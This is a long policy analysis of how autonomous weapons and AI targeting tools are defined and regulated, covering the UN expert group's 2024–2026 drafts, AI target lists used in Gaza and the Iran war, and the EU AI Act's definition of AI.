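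Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). If the September ruling stands, a supplier that puts limits on its part risks losing its other defence business, which makes refusal more expensive for the next company.

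There is no public sign that the refusal delayed any autonomous weapon. Anthropic never cut the Pentagon off, and it offered either to keep supplying Claude with the two limits in place or to help with the move to another provider. The seven months are therefore how long it took the department to get rid of the limits. Hegseth was only partly right about *b*, since other vendors were available at once but their products took much longer to integrate.

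### What delay and added cost are worth

A control that only raises costs can still reduce the number of weapons. If the part in the model goes into a drone that costs 100, a fixed budget buys about 4 percent fewer drones when the drone's cost rises by 4, and about 17 percent fewer when it rises by 20.

Hayes and CAR cite an estimate that one Russian plant built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in the first eight months of 2024. Under the model's invented costs, the smaller rise would have cut that total by about 180 drones, or roughly nine days of output, and the larger one by about 780, or nearly six weeks. Having 780 fewer drones would matter to a city under attack. But Russia's drone budget is not fixed, and a government that gives a weapon priority can cover the extra cost by cutting other spending.

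A delay is most useful when the other side takes advantage of it. Four months without a key part could matter a great deal during an offensive, or if the defender is about to receive new air defences. The same delay is much less useful if the aim is to keep a country from ever having a weapon, because the maker spends those months finding a substitute.

Controlling a part now may leave a government with less influence and less information later. Judging by Russia's Kh-69 missile, a weapon maker cut off from foreign chips may learn to rely on domestic ones, which no foreign government can withhold. Investigators also lose a source of evidence, because they trace weapons through foreign manufacturers' sales records, and a Russian chip factory will not share its own. The better the existing substitute, the less the government gains from the control.

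Small drones already have good substitutes for recognition software. If a government controlled only trained models, a maker's costs would rise by little more than the price of fitting a spool of optical fibre.

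## Weapons that choose targets without AI

A drone controlled through an optical fibre can withstand jamming while a pilot keeps choosing the target. Other weapons choose targets themselves without AI, and armed forces have used them for decades. A law that defined autonomous weapons by their use of AI would not cover these. Diplomats at the UN talks have instead tried to define autonomous weapons by what they do.

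### Guns, shells and missiles that pick their own targets

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and Sari notes that more than twenty other countries have adopted it. In automatic mode it searches the sky, detects an object, assesses whether it is a threat, tracks it, fires and checks the result, all without crew input. It does this by applying fixed rules to radar measurements such as an object's speed and course.

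A weapon that follows fixed rules can select the wrong target. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri launched a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the cloud, and a few rounds hit the Missouri.

Some munitions also search for targets on the ground. The SMArt 155's submunitions look for vehicles, and the Harpy looks for radars. Like the Harpy, the American HARM missile follows a radar's emissions to their source, but its crew normally fires it at a radar they have already identified. Sari argues that such a missile only refines its aim at a target somebody else chose, whereas the Harpy selects which radar to hit. He would place a homing missile closer to the Harpy if its crew widened the search so that it could attack any radar of a certain type in an area, even though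 its electronics would be the same.

Mines are the most disputed example, since the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons and Sari does not. But nobody in that dispute claims that a mine needs AI to be autonomous, and both the ICRC and the UN's disarmament office hold that a weapon can be autonomous without it.

AI does change where armies can use these weapons. Sari points out that armies have so far used them mainly in places with few civilians, against things that are military by nature, such as missiles and warplanes. Machine learning makes it easier to recognise more kinds of targets in more cluttered surroundings. It may also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, a concern that Anews attributes to the UN.

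One of the main legal difficulties is the same with or without AI. The ICRC (2026) argues that commanders must make sure every strike an autonomous weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. They can do this only by tightly limiting the weapon and its surroundings. The ICRC sees particular problems with objects that are military targets only because of how they are being used. A farm lorry loaded with ammunition, for instance, looks the same as it did before it was loaded, so neither a stored pattern nor a trained model can identify it as a target by its shape.

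### How the UN definition changed

The UN talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, began circulating a draft that he revised after each round. The group calls its definition a "working characterisation" because many governments did not want to commit to a legal definition. The versions below come from the Congressional Research Service (2025), the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), Sari's history of the drafts and a United Nations (2026) transcript of the final session.

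| Version | How the weapon and its parts belong together | What the system does to a target |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "identify, select, and engage" |
| June 2026 | combination with "functionally integrated" components | "identify, select, and engage" |
| Chair's redraft, final session of 2026 | parts "that operate together" | "identify, select, and engage", "with lethal force" |

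All four versions describe a combination of one or more weapons and technological components that works without intervention by a human operator.

The phrase "technological components" matters because the part that chooses the target may be outside the weapon. For example, the signature drone could send its video to a computer in a van, which would compare the images with the stored pattern and order the attack. The maker could then argue that the drone selects nothing and that the van is not a weapon. That argument fails if the law treats the drone and the van as one system.

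The word "integrated" alone allowed the maker's argument, since the drone and the van are separate machines. Mexico's delegate said "functionally integrated" was crucial because it showed that the parts need not be physically joined. In den Bosch nevertheless replaced it with "that operate together", which he thought meant the same thing and would be easier to translate. The British delegate preferred the new wording and agreed with earlier speakers that "functionally integrated" had no settled meaning. Russia also accepted the change. Australia's delegate had understood that the wording was not meant to cover AI decision-support systems that only supply information to a weapon.

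None of the four versions mentions AI. Nigeria's delegate praised the characterisation as technologically neutral, and Bulgaria's said this would keep it valid as technology developed. If it had referred to AI models, the maker of the signature drone could easily have argued that it didn't cover the drone. The reference would also have raised the question of which programs count as AI models, which is unrelated to whether a person approves the strike.

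### The dispute over "identify"

Under the November 2024 wording, a weapon could qualify by either identifying or selecting targets, as long as it also engaged them. The later versions require all three, so a government can exclude its weapon just by showing that a person identified the targets.

Whether that would work depends on what "identify" means. The operator of the signature drone loads the pattern of a particular type of armoured vehicle before launch. If identifying a target means choosing what kind of object to attack, the operator identifies it and the drone falls outside the definition. If it means establishing that an object on the road is one of those vehicles, the drone identifies it.

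Almost no weapon would qualify on the first reading. Sari notes that people generally assume autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets but match what they sense against a profile that humans have set. The most often cited exception is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that a UN panel said had a true "fire, forget and find" capability when it was used in Libya in 2020. Sari replies that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the weapon developed and validated its targets on board. The trained drone would not qualify either, because its developers chose the pictures from which it learned what to attack.

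The word "identify" was controversial enough that the chair revised the section in September 2025, and the delegations spent the next day on new wording from the ICRC (Varella 2025, *Make It or Break It*). By December the draft kept the word but included a sentence providing that a system still qualifies when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, which rules out the worst reading of "identify."

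Sari thinks the group has put too much weight on the words that join the three functions. In his view, a machine never identifies or selects targets entirely on its own, so a definition should look at how the operator and the system divide that work. He is probably right, and the chair moved the drafts in that direction by adding a second sentence on what people must decide.

### A specific group of targets

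By June 2026 the draft excluded systems for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This keeps a missile fired at a chosen ship out of the definition even though the missile steers itself. But a "group" can be as broad as every enemy vehicle in a valley, and an operator who names that group has not decided which vehicle the drone will hit.

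Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia wanted the text to say "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each target in the group. In den Bosch preferred "specific group of targets", arguing that the other order would make "group" pointless because the text could then just refer to specific targets.

On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, he stated for the record how he read the phrase. He said a specific group is one that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still falls within the definition on his reading.

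On this reading, whether the signature drone meets the definition can depend on its orders. If the operator sends it against the six vehicles that have just left a depot, the exclusion applies because the operator has determined the group. The exclusion does not apply if the operator sends the drone to attack any vehicle of that type on the same road, even though it might hit the same vehicle.

Ireland and Brazil worried about the time that passes after the operator chooses a target. The six vehicles may have carried soldiers when they left the depot but be carrying wounded people by evening. In den Bosch responded by proposing that personnel must also determine "the moment of engagement", chiefly because some weapons lie dormant for long periods. Singapore's delegate pointed out that a person who fires a torpedo at a moving ship cannot determine exactly when it will hit. The British delegate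 feared that the phrase would cover munitions already in use and suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. Singapore and Britain were right about the phrase, but Ireland's concern remains valid because an operator's knowledge of a target does go out of date.

### What the group adopted

The group's final report, listed by UNODA (2026) as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated 4 September 2026, but delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th after the chair proposed that they "stop the clock". The report is not binding, but Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that it could open the way to formal treaty negotiations.

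The characterisation is in paragraph 25. Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, which presumably refers to lethal force. A weapon therefore fits the characterisation even if its operator usually switches the autonomous mode off.

Lethal force had been one of the hardest points. South Korea and Russia wanted the opening sentence to mention lethality, but Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon that took off a civilian's leg without killing anyone would then be excluded. In den Bosch answered that the group needed the phrase to reach consensus, and that another part of the paragraph protected Panama's position. Under that part, a system still counts even if a particular use causes no deaths. The signature drone is therefore covered even when the vehicle it destroys is empty.

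A definition based on capability fits awkwardly with the exclusion for chosen targets. A homing missile that can search a wide area is capable of selecting targets on every flight, but the exclusion applies when its crew has picked the target. The same missile could therefore count as an autonomous weapon on one flight but not on the next. This is tolerable in a rule about use, because a commander knows the missile's orders. It would be a serious problem in a rule about manufacture or export, because the missile must be classified before anyone has given it orders.

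China wanted the definition to depend on a system's purpose. Its delegate warned that an autonomous system meant to mark or illuminate targets might kill someone by accident and so count as a lethal weapon. He proposed limiting the definition to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". In den Bosch replied by citing the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was built to shoot down aircraft but turned out to be excellent against tanks. China's wording would also have excluded both drones, since their makers could say they designed them to destroy vehicles.

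### Three weapons under four definitions

The ICRC's definition covers any weapon system that selects and engages targets without human intervention, however simple the choice.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is almost as broad. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes systems that a person supervises and can override, such as the Phalanx. Semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, are intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The dispute over "specific group" is partly about this category. The Congressional Research Service found the UN group's November 2024 wording similar to the American definition. The directive does not apply to mines.

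China set out a much narrower class of weapons in its 2022 working paper, *CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6* (2022). It describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features, and a system must have all of them:

- it is lethal;
- it works without human intervention or control throughout its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

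China suggested that governments could deal with such weapons the way they had dealt with blinding lasers. The table applies China's test and the other three definitions to the landmine, the signature drone and the trained drone.

| Definition | Landmine | Signature drone | Trained drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Autonomous, though unsophisticated | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Outside, because the directive excludes mines | Autonomous | Autonomous |
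| UN group, September 2026 | Probably outside | Autonomous unless the operator picks the specific target or group | Same as the signature drone |
| China's unacceptable class, 2022 | Outside, because it cannot learn | Outside | Outside |

Every definition classifies the two drones the same way, even China's, which is the only one that refers to learning. The trained drone learned to recognise vehicles before launch, but its model stays fixed in flight. It also attacks only one type of vehicle, so it does not kill regardless of target. The landmine comes closer to China's unacceptable class than the trained drone. It can be lethal, works without human control, usually cannot be recalled and explodes under soldiers and children alike. The only feature it clearly lacks is the ability to learn.

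It is less clear whether the UN definition covers landmines than whether it covers the drones. Sari reports that governments in the group widely regard mines as outside the definition, partly because the convention's protocol on mines already governs them. He adds that a typical mine compares no candidates and applies no criteria. But an anti-vehicle mine that detects the sound of a tank and ignores lorries does apply a criterion. Under a test of capability, its owner would have to rely on the group's understanding that the definition excludes mines.

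Critics have said that few real weapons could meet China's test, and a paper quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the threshold extremely high. Chinese delegates interviewed for the paper did not think the definition was narrow, because they expected weapons with no human oversight to become possible soon, especially in countries like the United States. They may be right about oversight, but a weapon would also have to be impossible to stop to meet the test, and few armies would want to buy such a weapon.

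### How broad the definition should be

Governments that want a narrow definition of autonomous weapons usually begin by pointing to the defences they already own. In the final session, Czechia's delegate warned against wording that would automatically include air and missile defences or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets. A ship's crew, for example, may have only seconds to stop a missile, so these defences would be too slow to work if the rules required a person to approve each shot.

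The definition itself bans nothing, so the force of this objection depends on the rules that follow it. In another United Nations (2026) transcript, Switzerland's delegate described the text's logic as two-tiered, with some systems prohibited and others regulated. A government can accept that the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon and then write rules that a ship's defensive gun can meet. The Pentagon's directive already works this way. It requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts supervised systems that fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks.

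Governments still have reason to worry, because they don't know what rules a later treaty will attach to a definition they agree to now. Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that its references to human control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate went further in a later meeting, arguing that autonomous weapons could reduce harm under the laws of war and saying he saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

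France gave a different reason for not worrying about weapons that fall outside the definition. Its delegate said that they are still subject to the law of armed conflict, so there is no legal void. This is a good answer for landmines, which have their own protocol, and in most states anti-personnel mines also fall under the Mine Ban Convention. It is a weaker answer for the signature drone, which no treaty names. The general law would still forbid an indiscriminate attack with it, but a commander who launched it would have none of the duties the new text adds for autonomous weapons, such as limits on the types of target, the area and how long the weapon operates.

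The ICRC (2026) argued in its paper for the August session that every later provision depends on the definition and that governments must not narrow it. The campaign groups also want a broad definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. Every extra condition gives manufacturers another way to design a weapon that falls outside the definition, which is why Ireland's delegate called the proposal to add "designed to" a loophole.

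The best argument for a narrow scope is that agreement may depend on it, as it seems to have done with blinding lasers. The September report is evidence against this, because China, Russia and the United States all joined the consensus on wording that is based on capability and does not mention AI or learning. This is limited evidence, though, since agreeing to a non-binding text committed them to little.

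On balance the broad definition is better, provided the duties attached to it vary with the weapon. A treaty can address concerns about ship defences and homing missiles with specific rules, but if its definition leaves out the signature drone, none of its later rules can cover it.

### Manufacture, transfer and the next two years

The September report says less about how weapons are made than earlier drafts did. A much-revised paragraph was deleted by in den Bosch on 3 September. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He suggested that the subject might return in negotiations on an instrument. Austria's and Brazil's delegates regretted the loss, Austria's because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. Armenia's delegate separately wished that the text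 had addressed transfers of autonomous weapons and the risk of their diversion.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other cuts made in the final version, which it blames on Russia and the United States, among others. The text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or a weapon's predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It now refers only to international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) instead of international law as a whole.

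The loss of "explainability" probably matters more for the trained drone than for the signature drone, since an engineer can open the signature drone's file of stored patterns and see what the program searches for. But the chair told the next meeting that the report still requires that people can understand an autonomous weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This applies to both drones, though an army may find it harder to satisfy with a trained model.

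Without a paragraph on manufacture, the report does little about the kit, because nobody has yet activated a drone that is still in boxes and no commander has planned an attack with it. Even the protocol on blinding lasers forbids their transfer, and the Mine Ban Convention forbids its parties to make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines.

In November, the convention's member states agreed on a two-year mandate under which a group of experts is to recommend whether the new instrument should be legally binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted the result and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee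 had called for negotiations the month before.

Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules by September. Seventy of them are parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members, but the convention works by consensus, so they cannot overrule the rest. Paragraph 25 also allows later revision of the definition, so China can propose its wording on design and purpose again.

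## AI that chooses targets from outside the weapon

In the AI target list case, software proposes the target and a person approves it, while the missile contains no AI and plays no part in the choice. The UN's characterisation of autonomous weapons would probably not cover this arrangement, even if the person barely looked at the target before approving it.

### Support at every phase of targeting

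In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) cover AI decision-support tools that can list targets, flag relevant information, forecast what an enemy will do or recommend a course of action. Armies used decision-support software long before machine learning, and some of it ran on fixed rules. Blanchard and Bruun reserve the AI label for tools built on newer methods, including large language models.

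They divide targeting into four phases and compare where each technology operates.

| Phase | What people do | What AI decision support may do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Commanders set the aims of the attacks | Run wargames; more direct help was mostly an aspiration in 2025 |
| Target development | Staff identify targets, list them and choose weapons | Nominate and rank targets, suggest munitions, estimate civilian harm |
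| Execution | Forces find and attack the target | Track the target, suggest an available weapon |
| Assessment | Staff judge whether the attack worked | Estimate the damage |

An autonomous weapon operates only in the execution phase of targeting, whereas decision-support software can affect every phase. The software can therefore make mistakes well before anyone fires. If it wrongly lists a farmhouse as a command post, a crew can hit the farmhouse exactly as ordered, with no error during execution.

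### Approval and automation bias

The ICRC excludes decision-support tools from its 2026 paper on autonomous weapons and covers them in a separate submission to the UN. The exclusion follows from the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. The user of such a weapon does not know exactly what it will hit. Someone who approves an entry on a target list does know the target, but may not know whether there was a good reason to list it.

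Blanchard and Bruun describe the risk from autonomous weapons as direct and the risk from decision-support tools as indirect. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it. A decision-support tool that makes the same mistake harms nobody until a person acts on its output. That person can therefore prevent the harm, but only if they check the output first.

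Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output more than one's own judgement. It is more dangerous when operators are hurried, because they have less time to find better information. Blanchard and Bruun write that in the worst case, the operator passively approves whatever the software recommends, and the army is in effect using an autonomous weapon.

Examining the screen more closely does not always help an operator catch a wrong recommendation. These tools are meant to filter a large amount of data down to what seems relevant, so even when the software works as designed, the operator may never see the fact that would have revealed the error.

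### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known example is Israel's Habsora. Blanchard and Bruun say that a person formally authorises each strike it recommends in Gaza, but that the system is reportedly set up to move quickly from recommendation to attack. Another Israeli system, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", uses phone locations to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target reaches a particular place.

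In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The military and the officers disagree about what the software did, but they disagree less about the procedure, since an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still rush it. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, sides with the officers. In GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026),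 he says operators accepted the recommendations "pretty uncritically" after the army had run tests and accepted the margin of error.

The approval records would be the most useful evidence because they would show how often analysts rejected a name and how long they took to decide. Without them, outsiders have to choose between the accounts of anonymous officers and those of an army defending its own conduct.

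### The pace of the Iran war

American forces used AI decision support on a larger scale when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Their main platform was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). In a demonstration described in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it turned an observed threat into a set of attack options for a commander.

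US Central Command, which ran the campaign, says people remained in charge. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI did the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could focus on higher-level analysis and verification. He called the software "tools, to assist human experts in a rigorous process".

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI at Utrecht University, notes in the Bulgarian report *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (Banker, 2026) that the coalition against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria took six months to hit about 2,000 targets, while US forces hit as many in Iran in four days.

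That is roughly 45 times the daily rate, but AI does not explain all of it. Islamic State's fighters were scattered and often moved, while Iran had bases and missile sites that planners could study for years. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening strikes as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If so, the United States reached about half that scale in 2003 without any of these tools.

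The pace also doesn't show how carefully anyone checked each target, because many people can check at once. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which can be done in a day with 21 people working at any given time. Some checks would take longer, such as those that have to wait for new satellite images. But an army that can carry out 1,000 strikes a day can usually provide enough people to check the targets.

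Using AI to choose targets creates a temptation to cut the people who check them. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, relaying investigations by American newspapers, reports that Maven let about 20 people do in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. If those 20 people also have to check the targets, part of the labor saved comes from weakening that safeguard.

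### What the strikes show about AI

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, many of them children. GZERO Media cites the strike as a case where people blamed AI without evidence that anyone had used it. According to Money.bg, the Pentagon's preliminary findings pointed to outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images showed that the school had been separated from a neighbouring military site since about 2017.

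If that account holds up, a ban on AI target lists might not have saved the school, since a person working from the same old file could have made the same mistake. Software might have caught the error by comparing the file with recent images. The failure was that nobody checked the target properly, and quicker approval makes that more likely whether a person or software proposes the target.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the rise, because the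 Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. Still, the findings weaken the claim that faster analysis alone protects civilians.

### Where a weapon system ends

The software that lists targets may be in a different country from the missile. The two count as one weapon system only if a lawmaker defines the term broadly enough to include both.

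*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper by Scharre and Horowitz (2015) for an American think tank, defines a weapon system very broadly, to include the munition, the platform that launches it, the sensor, the targeting process and any communications links the attack needs, even if these are spread over several platforms. Under this definition, the target-list software is part of the weapon system.

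But that does not make the system autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz call a weapon autonomous if it is meant to engage targets that no person has specifically chosen. In one of their examples, a pilot fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see, using only computer data such as the aircraft's speed, altitude and identification signals. The missile may not switch on its own seeker until it nears the target. They still class it as semi-autonomous because the pilot decided which aircraft to attack.

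Armies can cite this example to argue that AI target lists are nothing new, since pilots have relied on computers for decades to detect objects around them. But software that marks someone as a militant from phone and location data infers who that person is, rather than measuring an object as the pilot's computer does. The officer approving the target usually has no independent way to test that inference in the time available.

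Swarms spread the functions across machines during the attack itself. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate their actions to carry out a shared task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, separate three questions about running one:

- Command: what orders do people give?
- Control: how do the swarm's algorithms divide up the work, for example through one central robot or several squad leaders?
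- Coordination: how do the robots carry out the work together, for example by following a leader, voting or bidding for tasks?

Nobody can usefully steer each robot in a large swarm, so Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that human control has to move to the swarm as a whole. In 2020, they described swarms as not yet operational. By September 2025, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Ukrainian units were using software that let small groups of drones coordinate their strikes.

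Suppose one drone in a swarm carries the camera, a second runs the recognition software and a third carries the warhead. No single drone both finds and attacks a target, but the group does. A definition would include this swarm only if it covered components operating together, rather than each machine separately.

The operator's orders matter, as they do for a single drone. If a commander sends the swarm against a particular convoy, a person has chosen the targets, even though the drones work out which of them hits which truck. The ICRC also objects that the collective behaviour of complex swarms may be predictable only in terms of probability, and it concludes that those relying on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

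### From the list to the launcher

Whether the UN group's earlier phrase "functionally integrated" would cover a target list depends on how the list reaches the weapon.

In the simplest case, the software sends each new target straight to a launcher, which fires at the coordinates. "Functionally integrated" should cover the software and launcher together, as it does the drone controlled by a computer in a van, because the data link makes them one system that identifies, selects and engages. This should hold even if the software picked the target days earlier, since the wording sets no time limit and no person has made the choice in the meantime.

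The chair's replacement wording, which refers to parts that "operate together", should give the same result. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September session, shows delegations supporting it for different reasons. South Africa's delegate liked it because it reflected functions carried out as part of a broader set of systems. Israel's delegate said it eased concerns that "functionally integrated" was ambiguous and potentially too broad. The delegations may later disagree about how much the new wording covers.

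Bulk approval is a harder case. A commander might approve 200 entries in the morning and leave the launcher to work through them during the day. The characterisation excludes systems when people determine the specific target or group of targets. Israel's delegate argued that once people have determined "the specific target or specific targets", a human has already made the critical judgement. That would probably exclude a launcher working through the 200. Norway's delegate read the exclusion more narrowly. On that reading, a group must have a clear common identity in space and time, as one convoy on one road does, so several named fighters in different parts of the battlefield do not qualify.

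Norway's reading makes more sense for target lists. A commander cannot keep track of 200 separate situations all day, and a building that was empty in the morning may have people in it by the afternoon.

In the last case, the software chooses targets and a person has a few seconds to accept or reject each one before the launcher fires. Under the ordinary meaning of the text, pressing the button is human intervention, so the system falls outside the characterisation even if the person gives the decision little thought. But if operators can switch off the approval step, the system falls within the characterisation even while that step is on, because the chair's test is what a system can do. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air defence system, which has both a manual and an automatic mode. A maker could stay outside the characterisation by leaving out the automatic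 mode and requiring a person to approve each target.

A minimum time for approval would be a poor remedy, because a few seconds may be enough to confirm that an object diving at a ship is a missile, while an hour may be too little to judge who lives in an apartment block. A better rule would require that operators can see the evidence behind a recommendation, ask for more, and refuse it without being punished for the delay. An army could test whether this works by adding targets it knows to be wrong and counting how many its operators reject.

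The December 2025 draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts says states should take measures to prevent and reduce automation bias. That provision covers only lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it does not apply when a human approves targets from an ordinary list, which is where the bias does most harm.

The ordinary rules on attacks still bind whoever approves a strike, and that person cannot pass responsibility to the software. It is less clear whether governments must review the software's legality before using it, as parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must for new weapons. The ICRC says they should if the software is built into a weapon platform or influences how weapons are used. Blanchard and Bruun say it may be difficult to reconstruct how the software reached a recommendation, which would make it harder to hold anyone to account.

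### Three ways to respond

Blanchard and Bruun set out three policies that governments could adopt.

One option is to include AI decision support in the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Delegates there have spent more than ten years on human control and accountability, and they could apply that experience without setting up a new forum. But the talks are technology-neutral, so delegates might neglect problems specific to AI, such as the collection of personal data, and lose touch with work on AI in fields like health care and policing. Decision support also covers far more than targeting, so delegates would have to pick out a narrow part of it or spread their time too thinly.

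This option is less attractive under the two-year mandate that the treaty's members agreed in November, because they have little time and work by consensus. Adding the software that armies are using in current wars would give reluctant governments another reason to hold up the text.

Another option is to start a separate process, perhaps in the General Assembly's disarmament committee or in a new working group. It could examine surveillance, human rights and every phase of targeting, but it would need money, expertise and time to agree on its scope. Since operators can switch a system like Patriot from one category to the other, two sets of talks might produce conflicting rules for the same machine. A process limited to AI would also leave out target lists compiled by fixed rules, which an officer could approve just as carelessly.

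The third option is to take no specific approach and rely on general principles for military AI. This is the most flexible option and the easiest to agree on, but Blanchard and Bruun expect it to produce only high-level statements, without detailed measures against particular risks. This approach would do little about a 20-second approval, since every government involved already says people make the decisions.

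Blanchard and Bruun think that the evidence could justify any of the three options and that the choice depends on political appetite. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process that builds on lessons from the autonomous weapons talks. A dedicated process does seem best for most of the subject, including data, legal reviews and the staffing of checks. But the question of what counts as human intervention belongs in the autonomous weapons talks, because the answer determines which weapons their definition covers. If delegates leave it open, a manufacturer could take an autonomous launcher outside the rules by adding a button for an operator to press.

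## Rules that apply only to AI, and the routes that use none

Adding a button to an autonomous launcher may take it outside the UN definition, but the launcher must then wait for somebody to press it. A rule that applies only to AI is easier to avoid, because a manufacturer can do the same job with ordinary software.

The argument against AI-only rules has three premises:

1. The harm comes from what a system does, whatever technique it uses.
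2. Someone can build a system that does the same thing without AI.
3. The rule applies only if the system is AI or contains it.

If all three hold, the rule leaves open a way to do the harm it was meant to prevent. The signature drone is an example. A ban on AI weapons would remove the trained drone from the market but leave the signature drone, which does the same job with a stored pattern.

This conclusion is about only one rule, and other laws may cover the route that doesn't use AI. The argument also fails if AI makes the harm worse than the older method could, if there is no older method, or if the rule doesn't depend on AI.

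### What counts as AI in Europe

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition depends mainly on the word "infers". A recital, one of the explanatory notes that open the Act, adds that the definition should not cover software running on rules defined solely by people.

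In February 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which it described as non-binding in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025). The fuller text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July. It defines inference broadly, covering both machine learning and programs that reason from facts and rules written down by experts, so an early expert system for medical diagnosis can be AI even though it learned nothing from data. A system also doesn't have to keep learning after its release to qualify.

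The Commission excludes a good deal of simpler software, such as a database that filters customers by what they bought, a chess program that searches possible moves using a hand-written scoring rule, and a shop's sales forecast that just predicts the average. It also excludes some systems that can infer, such as those that speed up established optimisation methods, because it says they do only "basic data processing". The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a technique falls into this category.

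The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that how long people have used a system should be irrelevant. This objection is sound if the Act is meant to prevent harm. The Phalanx gun has run on fixed rules since 1980, and its long use did not prevent it from hitting a ship by mistake.

It is unclear whether the signature drone's software meets the Act's definition of AI. The Commission lists "matching" among the operations of knowledge-based AI, but it lists "pattern recognition" among the older methods that fall outside the definition, and comparing an image with a stored outline is arguably both. The program probably falls outside, because engineers chose the features and the program applies a fixed test to them. But the Commission says that no list can settle such cases automatically, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively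 interpret the Act.

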